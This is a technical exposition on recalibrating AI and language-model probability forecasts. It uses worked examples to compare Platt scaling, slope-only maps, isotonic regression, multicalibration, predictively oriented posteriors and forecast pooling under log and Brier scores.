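Recalibrating an AI forecaster with a slope and no intercept resembles holding the mean at zero. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 50% whatever the slope. A slope that turns 70% into 80% must also turn 30% into 20%. A slope alone can therefore correct hedging or overconfidence, but not a tendency to overstate every probability.

Suppose a system assigns a 30% probability to half its events and 70% to the other half. Events in the first group happen 10% of the time and those in the second happen 50% of the time, so every forecast is 20 points too high. Adjusting the slope changes 70% to some value q and 30% to 1 − q. The outcome forecast as more likely occurs 90% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, or 70% overall. The best q is therefore 70%, so the best slope is 1, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. The result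 is the same under the log score, the Brier score and any other strictly proper score that treats "yes" and "no" alike.

The best slope differs between the two scores for the earlier system, which gives 70% and 95% to events that all happen 90% of the time. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

| System | Correction | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too cautious at 70%, overconfident at 95% | Slope chosen by log score | 0.110 | 0.393 |
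| Too cautious at 70%, overconfident at 95% | Slope chosen by Brier score | 0.095 | 0.541 |
| Too cautious at 70%, overconfident at 95% | Slope and intercept | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 20 points too high everywhere | Slope chosen by either score | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 20 points too high everywhere | Slope and intercept | 0.170 | 0.509 |

For the first system, choosing the slope by the Brier score improves that score and makes the other considerably worse, which is the same kind of effect as updating the ARCH model on one tail. For the second system, the choice of score has no effect, although the forecasts are badly wrong. For both systems, adding an intercept gives the best result on both scores if enough questions have resolved to estimate it.

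The second system also shows why a small improvement from recalibration is hard to interpret. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that a small gain in the log score may mean there was little miscalibration to remove. For this system, adjusting the slope gains nothing because it can't make the correction the forecasts need. The evaluator can tell which explanation applies by comparing the average stated probability with the overall frequency of events, which are 50% and 30% here.

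## Is the best forecaster in a wrong class calibrated?

The best forecaster in a wrong class is generally not calibrated. Suppose an AI system gives a 60% probability to half of its events and 99% to the other half, and that 70% of the first group and 80% of the second happen. Suppose also that an evaluator can correct the forecasts only by multiplying their log-odds by a slope.

| Correction | Events given 60% | Events given 99% | Average Brier score |
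|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 99% | 0.208 |
| Best slope by log score (0.32) | 53% | 81% | 0.199 |
| Best slope by Brier score (0.34) | 53% | 83% | 0.199 |
| Slope 0.129 and intercept 0.795 | 70% | 80% | 0.185 |
| True frequency | 70% | 80% | 0.185 |

The 60% forecasts need a slope of 2.09 and the 99% forecasts need a slope of 0.30, so no single slope corrects both. The best slope is close to the one the 99% forecasts need, because their log-odds are 11 times as large and the same change in slope moves them much further. It removes most of the error at 99% but makes the 60% forecasts worse, from 10 points too low to 17 points too low.

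More data only concentrate the posterior around this wrong map. With the log score, w = 1 and a wide prior, the 95% interval for the corrected value of a 60% forecast runs from 52% to 55% after 100 questions and from 53.1% to 53.4% after 10,000, but the true frequency is 70%. Averaging over the posterior then hardly changes the forecast, because the slopes in it are nearly equal.

Changing the learning rate does not help either. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that once the posterior has concentrated, any learning rate within a fixed positive range gives almost the same posterior predictive. They add that the best candidate in a misspecified class is not calibrated, so the averaged forecast isn't either. This is usually true, but not always. A model that gives every prompt the same probability is misspecified when prompts vary in difficulty, yet the best such probability is the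 overall frequency, which is perfectly calibrated.

### Calibrated forecasts leave nothing simple to improve

Suppose the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen 60% of the time. Replacing every 70% with 60% would improve the expected value of any strictly proper score. If the forecaster is calibrated, no such replacement helps, because each forecast already equals the frequency of the events. Błasiok and colleagues show that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function of its forecasts has a better expected score.

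Real forecasters are at best nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It uses the *smooth calibration error*. Write F for the forecast and let η be a function that takes values between −1 and 1 and never changes faster than the forecast does. The error is the largest value that such a function can give to

E[(Y − F) η(F)].

The smooth calibration error can be read as a gambler's best expected profit per question. A contract costs F, the forecast probability, and pays 1 if the event happens. The gambler sees only the price and buys η(F) contracts, or sells them if η(F) is negative, but may change the stake only gradually as the price changes. The error is zero if and only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

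Now let G be the largest fall in the expected Brier score from replacing F with F + η(F), where η again changes no faster than the forecast and the result stays between 0 and 1. With ε for the smooth calibration error, the bounds are

ε² ≤ G ≤ 2ε.

Both follow from expanding a square:

E(Y − F − η(F))² = E(Y − F)² − 2E[(Y − F) η(F)] + E[η(F)²].

The middle term can lower the score by at most 2ε and the last term can only raise it, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound comes from adjusting the forecasts by ε times the gambler's best η. This lowers the score by 2ε² − ε²E[η(F)²], which is at least ε² because |η| ≤ 1. If an adjusted forecast falls outside [0, 1], moving it to the nearest endpoint can only improve the score.

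In the example, the slope with the best log score gives prices of 53 and 81 cents. The gambler buys one contract whenever the price is 53 cents, since it is worth 70 cents on average. A contract at 81 cents is slightly overpriced, but the gambler still has to buy 0.72 of one because the stake can only change gradually with the price. The profit is 7.8 cents per question, so ε is 0.078. A gradual adjustment to the forecasts is enough to move both groups to their true frequencies. It lowers the Brier score by 0.014, which is between the bounds of 0.006 and 0.157.

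For the log score, Błasiok and colleagues adjust the log-odds instead. The adjustment is at most 4 and changes no faster than the log-odds do. If no such adjustment lowers the expected log score by more than G, the smooth calibration error is at most √(G/2). For example, if G is 0.02, the error is at most 0.1. Conversely, a small calibration error limits how much these adjustments can lower the score, provided the error is measured on the log-odds scale. This converse would fail if the adjustments applied to the probabilities, as they do for the Brier score. Suppose events given nearly 0% happen 10% of the time and events given nearly 100% happen 90% of the time. The smooth calibration error is then only about 0.05, but moving the probabilities to 10% and 90% lowers the expected log score by an amount that grows without limit as the original forecasts approach 0% and 100%.

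A class of corrections avoids miscalibration if every gradual adjustment of a member gives another member. The set of slopes does not meet this condition because it contains no map that raises 60% to 70% while lowering 99% to 80%.

A forecaster with a small smooth error can still mislead someone who acts at a fixed threshold. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example in which three quarters of the events happen. Suppose the forecaster says 74% before every event that will happen and 76% before every one that won't. The smooth error is below 0.01, because a bettor whose bets change gradually with the forecast can hardly exploit a difference of two points. But a user who acts only on forecasts of at least 75% is wrong every time. Rossellini and colleagues therefore propose the *cutoff calibration error*, which is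 the largest value of |E[(Y − F) · 1(F in the interval)]| over all intervals of forecasts, such as all those above 75%. In the example it is 0.195.

### What log-score Platt scaling guarantees

Platt scaling has an intercept as well as a slope. Write L for the log-odds of the stated probability and z = aL + b for the corrected log-odds, so that F = σ(z). The log score is then

ln(1 + e^z) − Yz,

and its derivative with respect to z is F − Y. At the best slope and intercept, the expected derivatives with respect to b and a are both zero:

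E[F − Y] = 0 and E[L(F − Y)] = 0.

The first equation implies that the average corrected probability equals the base rate. Together, the two equations imply that the errors are uncorrelated with the stated log-odds, so the corrected forecasts are neither too extreme nor too moderate on the whole. If we ignore the prior, both equations hold exactly in the sample the evaluator used for the fit.

Dropping the intercept removes the first guarantee. In the two-group example, the best slope by log score gives an average forecast of 67%, although 75% of the events happen. Switching to the Brier score removes both guarantees, because its derivatives multiply each error by F(1 − F). This factor is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.01 for one of 99%, so errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% get little weight.

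Medical statisticians have names for these levels. *Calibration*, a guide to assessing clinical risk models, calls a match with the base rate "mean calibration". "Weak calibration" also requires that the predicted risks are, on average, neither too spread out nor too close together. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* sets out the full hierarchy and calls calibration in the ordinary sense "moderate calibration". Log-score Platt scaling achieves weak calibration, so applying it again to the corrected forecasts would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

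Weakly calibrated forecasts can be wrong at every value. Suppose a system forecasts 20%, 50% and 80% equally often, and the corresponding events happen 25%, 40% and 85% of the time. The differences are +5, −10 and +5 points. They sum to zero, and they are uncorrelated with the forecasts' log-odds because the errors at 20% and 80% are equal while the log-odds there are opposite. The Platt scaling map with the best log score therefore leaves every forecast unchanged.

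That class includes a perfectly calibrated forecaster. With a slope and intercept of 0, every forecast becomes 50%, which is the base rate. Fitting by log score doesn't select this forecaster because it gives likely and unlikely events the same probability. Its Brier score is also worse than that of the uncorrected forecasts (0.250 against 0.190). Błasiok and colleagues give a similar example for logistic regression. Half the cases are non-events, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are events, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The event therefore has a 50% probability for inputs between −1 and 1 and is certain above 1. At an input of 1, the best logistic curve gives about 81%, which is far too high for cases just below and too low for those just above.

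A map with a positive slope is one-to-one, so it leaves discrimination unchanged. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) uses this fact to show that any difference in expected squared error between one-to-one maps is a difference in miscalibration. The positive slope with the best Brier score therefore also has the smallest average squared calibration gap. In the two-group example, the best calibration possible within the class still leaves a gap of 17 points in one group.

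How well Platt scaling calibrates forecasts depends on the true correction. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) identifies conditions under which Platt scaling becomes calibrated as data accumulate, the essential one being that the true correction is itself a line on the log-odds scale. Without such a condition, calibration is not guaranteed. Rossellini and colleagues construct a case with four stated values in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even with infinite data. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves more generally that no method restricted to one-to-one maps can guarantee calibration for every data-generating process, however large the sample.

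### Opposite questions and unseen extremes

The map with an intercept is exact for both groups in the first example, but only for questions phrased the same way. It turns 60% into 70%. If the question is instead whether the same event will *fail* to happen, and the system gives 40%, the map turns that into 68%, so the two corrected probabilities add up to 138%. The intercept corrects for "yes" being more common than the system predicted, but in the reversed question "yes" is less common than predicted.

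A slope without an intercept treats opposite questions alike, so if the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, they still do after the adjustment. If they don't, a slope above 1 can move their sum further from 100%. With a slope of √3, forecasts of 60% and 50% become 67% and 50%, and their sum rises from 110% to 117%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* found that, on a set of language model forecasts, a fixed slope of √3 worsened the Brier score and raised the squared error on opposite pairs by 61%. It slightly improved consistency among questions with several exclusive answers, where the squared error fell by 5%.

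The map is also poorly supported for stated values that were absent from the data. In the example, the system never stated a probability below 60%. If it later gives an event 1%, the fitted line corrects this to 55%. No resolved question supports that figure, which comes from assuming that the line continues below 60%.

### Letting the map bend

*Isotonic regression* requires only that the corrected probability never falls as the stated one rises, so the fit need not be a straight line. The method sorts the questions by stated probability and averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they are out of order. If five questions in ascending order resolve no, yes, no, yes, yes, the second and third are out of order, so the corrected probabilities are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. With enough data, it finds the right frequencies in the two-group example and in the example with three stated values.

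It also removes the disagreement between scores. According to *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019), the isotonic solution for yes-or-no outcomes is optimal under essentially any proper score. Each block of the step function has its own value, and the best value under both the log score and the Brier score is the observed frequency in that block.

Correcting forecasts with isotonic regression takes much more data. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fit to n yes-or-no outcomes has at most about 0.88n^(2/3) distinct values. With 1,000 questions that is 88 values, or an average of about 11 questions per value in the worst case. This limit grows more slowly than the number of questions, so with more data each value is averaged over more questions and becomes more reliable. The result gives the first bound on the average absolute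 gap between corrected probabilities and frequencies that holds for every data-generating process with independent questions. But the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions.

The bound on the cutoff calibration error shrinks faster, as 1/√n. With 95% confidence it is about 35/√n, which falls below 0.1 only after about 125,000 questions. These are worst-case figures, and the error should be smaller on ordinary data.

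Isotonic regression is riskiest for the lowest and highest forecasts. If every event in the top block happened, the method corrects those forecasts to exactly 100%, and the log score becomes infinite if a later event in that block doesn't happen. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested the method on 15 data sets with a measure of dangerous overconfidence. The measure flagged 6 data sets without recalibration, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

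A larger comparison, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), applied five recalibration methods to 21 kinds of classifier. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% on average but slightly raised the log score. Platt scaling lowered the log score by 9.8% on average but helped in only half the cases. *Beta calibration*, which has three parameters because it gives ln p and ln(1 − p) separate multipliers, lowered the log score by 13.7% and helped in 67% of cases. Some of these changes occurred because the classifiers had less training data when part of it was used for recalibration.

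The extra flexibility of isotonic regression has helped little on forecasting questions so far. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) recalibrated forecasts from outside sources on 4,974 questions and got Brier scores of 0.0756 with isotonic regression and 0.0757 with Platt scaling. *AIA Forecaster* found that isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling on its own language model forecasts.

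The concentration result of Loaiza-Maya and colleagues covers only classes with a fixed number of parameters, which gives a Bayesian a further reason to add a few parameters rather than fit a free curve. Adding a multiple of L² to the Platt scaling line fully corrects the example with 20%, 50% and 80%. This lowers the expected log score by 0.012 per question, while estimating the extra parameter from n questions adds roughly 1/(2n), so the term improves the expected score after about 40 questions. An 80% chance of detecting the bend at the 5% level requires about 330 questions. However, the fitted curve would turn a stated 1% into 95%, so the evaluator should restrict the prior to curves that never fall over the range of forecasts the system might give.

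### Errors that cancel between groups

A recalibration map applies the same correction to every question with the same forecast, whatever its topic. The corrected forecasts can therefore match the overall frequency of events while being far from the frequency within each topic.

A stricter condition, *multicalibration*, requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show how far off forecasts calibrated by topic can still be for smaller groups within a topic. They estimated the probability that answers from the language model Qwen3-8B were correct, and multicalibrated the estimates by topic. Among computer-security answers with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers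 were correct. The table splits these answers by the model's written reasoning.

| Reasoning | Average estimate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The standard remedy patches the forecasts repeatedly. Each patch finds the combination of group and stated value with the largest squared gap between the stated value and the observed frequency, weighted by how common the combination is, and replaces the stated value with the observed frequency. With exact frequencies, each patch lowers the Brier score by that weighted squared gap. On four question-answering benchmarks, adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topic groups alone. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can help only if they carry information about the errors that the existing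 groups miss.

Shrinking the groups until each contains a single question would not work. Multicalibrated forecasts would then have to equal the true probability of each event, and an evaluator who knew those probabilities would not need the AI system. Smaller groups also make the observed frequencies noisier. If the event happens about 70% of the time, chance moves the observed frequency in a group of 20 questions by about 10 points.

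Two forecasting systems let calibration maps differ between groups of questions but pull them towards a common map. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* penalizes the square of each question source's offset. When added to a summed log score, this penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the offset with a standard deviation of 0.71 on the log-odds scale. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* fits a slope and intercept to each group, then averages them with the overall slope and intercept. The group's own values get a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions, so a group with 50 ends up halfway between its own map and the common one.

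If a group's offset is unpenalized, optimizing the log score guarantees that the group's average forecast matches its base rate, but forecasts of a particular value can still be miscalibrated. For example, a topic's average can be correct even if its 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time, because other forecasts in the topic are too low.

### When language models need no correction

Some language models are well calibrated before anyone corrects them, and the link between calibration and local improvements may explain why. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, for example, answers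 with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

They prove that this holds perfectly if and only if a particular kind of adjustment cannot improve the model's log score on whole answers. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording in the largest group by e^τ, where τ depends only on the confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This adds τ to the log-odds of the confidence. For example, τ = −0.44 turns a confidence of 70% into 60%.

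The rest of the explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. Developers train a *base model*, the version before any instruction training, to minimize the log score on text. This training should find any easy adjustment that improves the score. Whether an adjustment is easy depends on whether the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first word. It does not need to identify the right answer.

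More than 650 evaluations supported the predictions that follow from this, using trivia, factual and mathematical questions and models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and size made little difference. Many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. In one family, the model stayed close to calibrated after training on example answers with the log score, but not after further training on human preferences.

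Reasoning before answering also made base models miscalibrated on mathematics. On school-level problems, models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 samples. As a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions it predicted well tended to be better calibrated.

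An AI forecaster usually differs from those base models in every relevant way: it has had further training, it reasons before answering, and it states its probability in words instead of revealing it through repeated samples. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't cover stated probabilities, and they expect calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Questions about future events may be different, so the forecasts still need to be checked against resolved questions, even if the log score in training was low.

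## Can averaging over models repair what a single best model cannot?

Averaging over models can correct an error that no single model in the class corrects, but only if the averaged forecast lies outside the class. An example is the AI system that gives 60% to half of its events, of which 70% happen, and 99% to the other half, of which 80% happen. No single slope corrects both groups, but averaging the forecasts from two slopes does.

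| Correction | Events given 60% | Events given 99% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single slope (0.34) | 53% | 83% | 0.199 |
| Slope 0.16 | 52% | 68% | 0.210 |
| Slope 20 | 100% | 100% | 0.250 |
| Average: 62% weight on slope 0.16, 38% on slope 20 | 70% | 80% | 0.185 |
| True frequency | 70% | 80% | 0.185 |

Each slope in the average scores worse on its own than the best single slope. A slope of 20 is absurd by itself, since it turns every forecast of 60% into a near certainty. A scoring-rule posterior weights each slope by its own score, so it would give both almost no weight.

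### The average score and the score of the average

In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) propose judging the averaged forecast instead. Let ν be a distribution of weights over the candidates, p_θ the forecast of candidate θ, and p_ν the average of these forecasts weighted by ν. Let s(p, y) be the penalty for forecast p when the outcome is y.

- The scoring-rule posterior minimises w Σᵢ E_ν[s(p_θ, yᵢ)] + KL(ν, π).
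- The *predictively oriented posterior* minimises w Σᵢ s(p_ν, yᵢ) + KL(ν, π).

The only change is that the average over candidates has moved inside the score. For the Brier score, the effect is easy to calculate:

E_ν[(p_θ − y)²] = (p_ν − y)² + Var_ν(p_θ).

The scoring-rule posterior therefore incurs an extra penalty whenever its candidates disagree. The two slopes in the table have an average score of 0.225, but their averaged forecast scores 0.185. The difference of 0.040 is the variance of their forecasts. Because 0.225 is worse than the 0.199 scored by the single slope of 0.34, the scoring-rule posterior concentrates on that slope.

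Grünwald and van Ommen recommend monitoring the corresponding gap for the log score as a sign of trouble. The predictively oriented posterior uses this gap.

McLatchie and colleagues say its weight on a candidate reflects the fraction of the data that the candidate describes best. A weight of 38% on a slope of 20 therefore doesn't mean that anyone should be 38% confident that 20 is the right slope.

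### Normal curves with a free centre

In the paper's simplest example, the model class consists of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre. McLatchie and colleagues drew 1,000 observations from each of four distributions. The first belonged to the model class. The second drew 20% of its observations from a normal distribution centred at −2 and 80% from one centred at 2. The third mixed three normal distributions equally, and the fourth was a t distribution with very heavy tails.

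For the 20–80 mixture, the single curve with the best log score is centred at 1.2, between the two clusters. Its 95% interval contains only 72% of the observations, and more data would not change that. An average that puts 20% of the weight on a curve centred at −2 and 80% on one centred at 2 matches the true distribution exactly.

McLatchie and colleagues used a different score, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares draws from the forecast with the observations. The scoring-rule posterior still settled around one centre in every case. The predictively oriented posterior also did so when the model class contained the true distribution. When the class didn't contain it, the predictively oriented posterior spread over several centres, and its forecasts followed the shape of the data much more closely than those of the scoring-rule posterior.

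### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees depend on what averaging could achieve with unlimited data. McLatchie and colleagues distinguish three kinds of misspecification:

- *Trivial* misspecification: no average beats the best single candidate.
- *Non-trivial* misspecification: some average beats every single candidate.
- *Convex recovery*: some average reproduces the true process exactly. This is a special case of non-trivial misspecification.

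Under non-trivial misspecification, the predictively oriented posterior provably has a better expected score than the scoring-rule posterior once the sample size n is large enough. Its expected score also approaches that of the best average over models, with an error of order log(n)/√n for bounded scores.

The proof compares both methods with the best single candidate. Let Δ be the amount by which the best average beats that candidate. In a large enough sample, the predictively oriented forecast beats the candidate by at least ¾Δ. The scoring-rule posterior has by then concentrated near the candidate, so its forecast can beat the candidate by at most ¼Δ. The predictively oriented forecast is therefore better than the scoring-rule posterior's by at least ½Δ. In the example with two slopes, Δ is 0.014 on the Brier score.

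The paper's introduction presents this as dominance in finite samples, but the theorem gives no sample size at which it begins. It also needs several assumptions:

1. The observations are independent draws from one process.
2. The score is convex, so an averaged forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. This is true of the log and Brier scores.
3. The average score in the sample approaches its expected value for all possible averages at once. The log score needs extra restrictions for this.
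4. The prior puts enough weight near the best single candidate, and the best average is not infinitely far from the prior in Kullback–Leibler divergence.
5. The learning rate w shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the total weight of the data grows as √n rather than n.

If one candidate is true, using the new posterior worsens the expected score only slightly, and the difference vanishes at least as fast as log(n)/√n. However, because of the slower learning rate, the theory only guarantees convergence to the true parameter at the rate n^(−1/4). At that rate, halving the distance takes 16 times as many observations, compared with four times at the usual rate.

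The result that the posterior itself settles on the best average is narrower. McLatchie and colleagues prove it only under convex recovery and further conditions, including a unique best average, though their experiments suggest that it holds more widely. The two-slope example has no unique best average. Many other combinations of slopes give the same forecasts of 70% and 80%, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

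### Which yes-or-no corrections an average can reach

Averaging over maps gains nothing when there is only one stated value, because a single map with another slope could produce the same result. If one map turns 60% into 52% and another turns it into 100%, some other slope would turn 60% into any given average of the two. Averaging helps in the example because a single slope has to fit two stated values.

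Averaging over slopes does not help at all when a system's 30% events happen 10% of the time and its 70% events happen 50% of the time. Without an intercept, every map turns these two forecasts into probabilities that add up to 100%, and so does every average of such maps. The true frequencies add up to 60%, so no average can match both. This misspecification is trivial in the paper's sense, even though the forecasts are badly wrong.

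The same symmetry also keeps the corrected probabilities of opposite events adding up to 100%. If a system gives 60% to an event and 40% to its opposite, the two-slope average corrects these to 70% and 30%. Adding an intercept fixed the same two groups, but made the corrected probabilities of opposite events add up to 138%.

Averages of full Platt scaling maps can do much more. With a steep slope and a suitable intercept, a map turns every forecast above some threshold into nearly 100% and every forecast below it into nearly 0%. Take the system that says 20%, 50% and 80% before events that happen 25%, 40% and 85% of the time, which no single Platt scaling map improves. The following weights correct it almost exactly:

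- 25% on a map that says yes to everything
- 15% on a map with its threshold between 20% and 50%
- 45% on a map with its threshold between 50% and 80%
- 15% on a map that says no to everything.

The same construction works for any correction that never decreases as the stated probability increases. Averaging over Platt scaling maps is therefore about as flexible as isotonic regression, with a prior that pulls towards moderate maps. That flexibility requires a similar amount of data.

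Like a single map, an average of maps still treats all questions with the same forecast alike, whatever their topic.

### Experiments with real and simulated data

McLatchie and colleagues also tested a yes-or-no problem that allows convex recovery. Two inputs are drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. The event is certain if the first input is positive and the second negative, impossible if the signs are reversed, and 50% likely otherwise. Two sharp rules, "yes if the first input is positive" and "yes if the second is negative", give exactly these probabilities when averaged equally.

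A single logistic model is limited to one diagonal boundary. At inputs of 1.8 and 0.2, the best such model by log score assigns the event a probability of 86%, but the true probability is 50%. The model's expected log score is about 0.465, compared with 0.347 for the true probabilities. With 1,000 simulated observations, the ordinary posterior was overconfident in this way, while the predictively oriented posterior recovered the true pattern almost exactly.

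One test on real data used a 21-parameter regression to predict the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The ordinary posterior's prediction intervals were too narrow at levels above 90%, because the data have a long tail that the regression can't produce. The predictively oriented posterior had far better coverage. The theory guarantees correct coverage in the limit only under convex recovery, so this result is evidence that the method can come close to correct coverage even when that condition fails.

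Their interpretation of another data set is less convincing. They modelled success in 5,988 putts by professional golfers as a logistic function of distance. The posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest may reflect two groups of golfers. The two-slope example produces the same pattern without any hidden groups, because the true correction has a different shape. The two peaks are therefore good evidence that one logistic curve doesn't fit, but weak evidence that there are two groups.

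*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) applied an approximate log-score version to a simulation of a contaminant moving through porous ground. This version gave better predictive uncertainty than standard inference. It also gave less biased parameter estimates when the model included terms for its own structural errors.

### The cost of scoring the average

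The predictively oriented posterior lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues require. Suppose the only candidate forecasts are "always 20%" and "always 80%", with equal prior weights, the log score and w = 1. One event happens and another doesn't. Updating on both at once leaves the forecast at 50%. Updating on the event that happened, then using the result as the prior for the other, gives 47%, while the opposite order gives 53%. An evaluator therefore has to keep all past questions and redo the calculation whenever a new one resolves.

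The posterior is also hard to compute. Each candidate's weight depends on all the other weights, so there is no formula for the density at a given θ. McLatchie and colleagues simulated a set of interacting particles, each a complete set of parameter values. The particles repel one another until they cover the useful candidates. The user has to choose the number of particles and the step size, and simple versions of the method are infeasible with many parameters.

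McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, remove much of this difficulty. They fix a number m of particles and give the whole set a density proportional to

π(θ₁) × … × π(θₘ) × exp(−m w Σᵢ s(p̄, yᵢ)),

where p̄ is the plain average of the m forecasts. This is a scoring-rule posterior again, except that each candidate is now a set of m models. With m = 1, it is the ordinary scoring-rule posterior. As m grows, the distribution of a single particle approaches the predictively oriented posterior, with a Kullback–Leibler error of order wn/m.

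Standard sampling software can work with this formula, including for models without derivatives. In one such model, of neutrons scattering off calcium nuclei, the ordinary posterior's 68% interval covered only half the observations, and the new posterior gave a more realistic spread.

With crime data from 85 French regions and m = 256, a general-purpose sampler took about four hours to produce 4,000 draws, while a specialised one took about two minutes. The specialised sampler works only for the log score and when mw is a whole number. With m = 16, it was about as fast as ordinary Bayesian sampling, and the forecasts were already significantly better than the ordinary posterior's.

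If m and w stay fixed, the formula also restores a kind of sequential update, in which each new outcome multiplies the density of every set by one more factor. But the learning rate in the theorems shrinks as n grows, so an evaluator who follows the theory still has to recalculate. The 2026 theory also leaves out input variables, such as the stated probability in a recalibration map.

For Platt scaling, an evaluator may not need sampling. If the candidates form a grid of slopes and intercepts, both terms of the objective are convex in the weights, so a standard optimiser can find the best weights.

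### Weighting several forecasters

An evaluator with forecasts from several AI systems or research teams faces the same choice. A *linear pool* is a weighted average of their forecasts, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Ordinary Bayesian model averaging uses each forecaster's posterior probability as its weight, so with enough data one forecaster gets nearly all the weight. *Stacking* instead chooses the weights that give the pool the best score, as *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) describes.

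Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior*, put a scoring-rule posterior on the pool weights. Each candidate θ is now a complete list of weights, and its score is the score of the resulting pool. The posterior still concentrates on one candidate, but that candidate is the best pool rather than the best single forecaster. They prove this for the continuous ranked probability score, assuming independent data, forecasters that don't change, and a unique best pool.

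In one simulation, the data came from two overlapping normal curves, and six single normal curves served as forecasters. With ten observations, model averaging already put nearly all its weight on one of the six. The stacked posterior came closer to the true distribution as the sample grew.

A prior is useful here because it can pull the weights toward equality, and equal weights are hard to beat, a pattern known as the "forecast combination puzzle". Wadsworth and Niemi tested this on 3,000 simulated epidemics with four forecasting models. Under a flat prior, each weight has a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Their stronger prior reduces the standard deviation to 3 points, which keeps the pool close to equal weights. The stronger prior gave the best average scores in most weeks, but its forecasts were less well calibrated than the flat prior's.

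Wadsworth and Niemi developed the method for FluSight, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's competition to forecast influenza hospitalizations. In an earlier draft of the paper, they compared four weighting methods on one-week-ahead forecasts for the 2023–24 season. The stacked posterior scored best in all 53 regions and in 28 of 29 weeks. Weighting each forecaster based on the exponential of its own score came second in 44 regions. Equal weights came third in 43 regions, and model averaging came last in 47.

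The comparison between the top two methods is the closest test on real data of scoring the pool against scoring its members. Scoring the pool did better in all 53 regions, but the regions shared one flu season, so these results aren't independent. The abstract of the 2025 version says only that the method's forecasts "often outperform" the others.

### Why the best pool can still be miscalibrated

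A weighted average of forecasts always lies between the lowest and highest of them. If every model gives a probability between 60% and 70% for events that happen half the time, no choice of weights can bring the average down to 50%.

Pooling also creates miscalibration when every forecaster is calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, unify several results of this kind. For yes-or-no events, the proof takes a few lines. Let A and B be two calibrated forecasts, Y the outcome, and M = cA + (1 − c)B their pool. Calibration implies that E[AY] = E[A²] and E[BY] = E[B²]. Therefore

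E[MY] = cE[A²] + (1 − c)E[B²] = E[M²] + c(1 − c)E[(A − B)²].

If the pooled forecast M were calibrated, E[MY] would equal E[M²], but E[MY] is larger whenever both forecasters get some weight and they sometimes disagree. The pool is therefore underconfident, meaning that outcomes vary more strongly with its forecasts than they would if it were calibrated.

Suppose half of all events happen, and each of two forecasters sees a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. The clues are independent given the outcome. When both point to yes, the odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time.

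| | Calibrated forecasters | Overconfident forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Each says, when its clue points to yes | 80% | 95% |
| Frequency when one forecaster's clue points to yes | 80% | 80% |
| Pool when both clues point to yes | 80% | 95% |
| Frequency when both clues point to yes | 94% | 94% |

No choice of weights can raise the calibrated forecasters' pooled forecast above 80%. Pooling the overconfident forecasters works almost perfectly, because pooling makes forecasts less confident, which offsets their overconfidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports in its literature review that pools of calibrated forecasts may be poorly calibrated, and that pooling can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident.

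Recalibrating after pooling corrects this. In the example, Platt scaling with a slope of 2 raises the calibrated forecasters' pooled forecast of 80% to 94% and leaves 50% unchanged. The Brier score is 0.160 for either forecaster alone, 0.131 for the pool and 0.118 for the recalibrated pool. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend a similar two-parameter map, the beta-transformed linear pool, which also works for numerical forecasts. It can correct a pool that is too wide or too narrow, but *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) notes that full calibration needs a more flexible family of maps.

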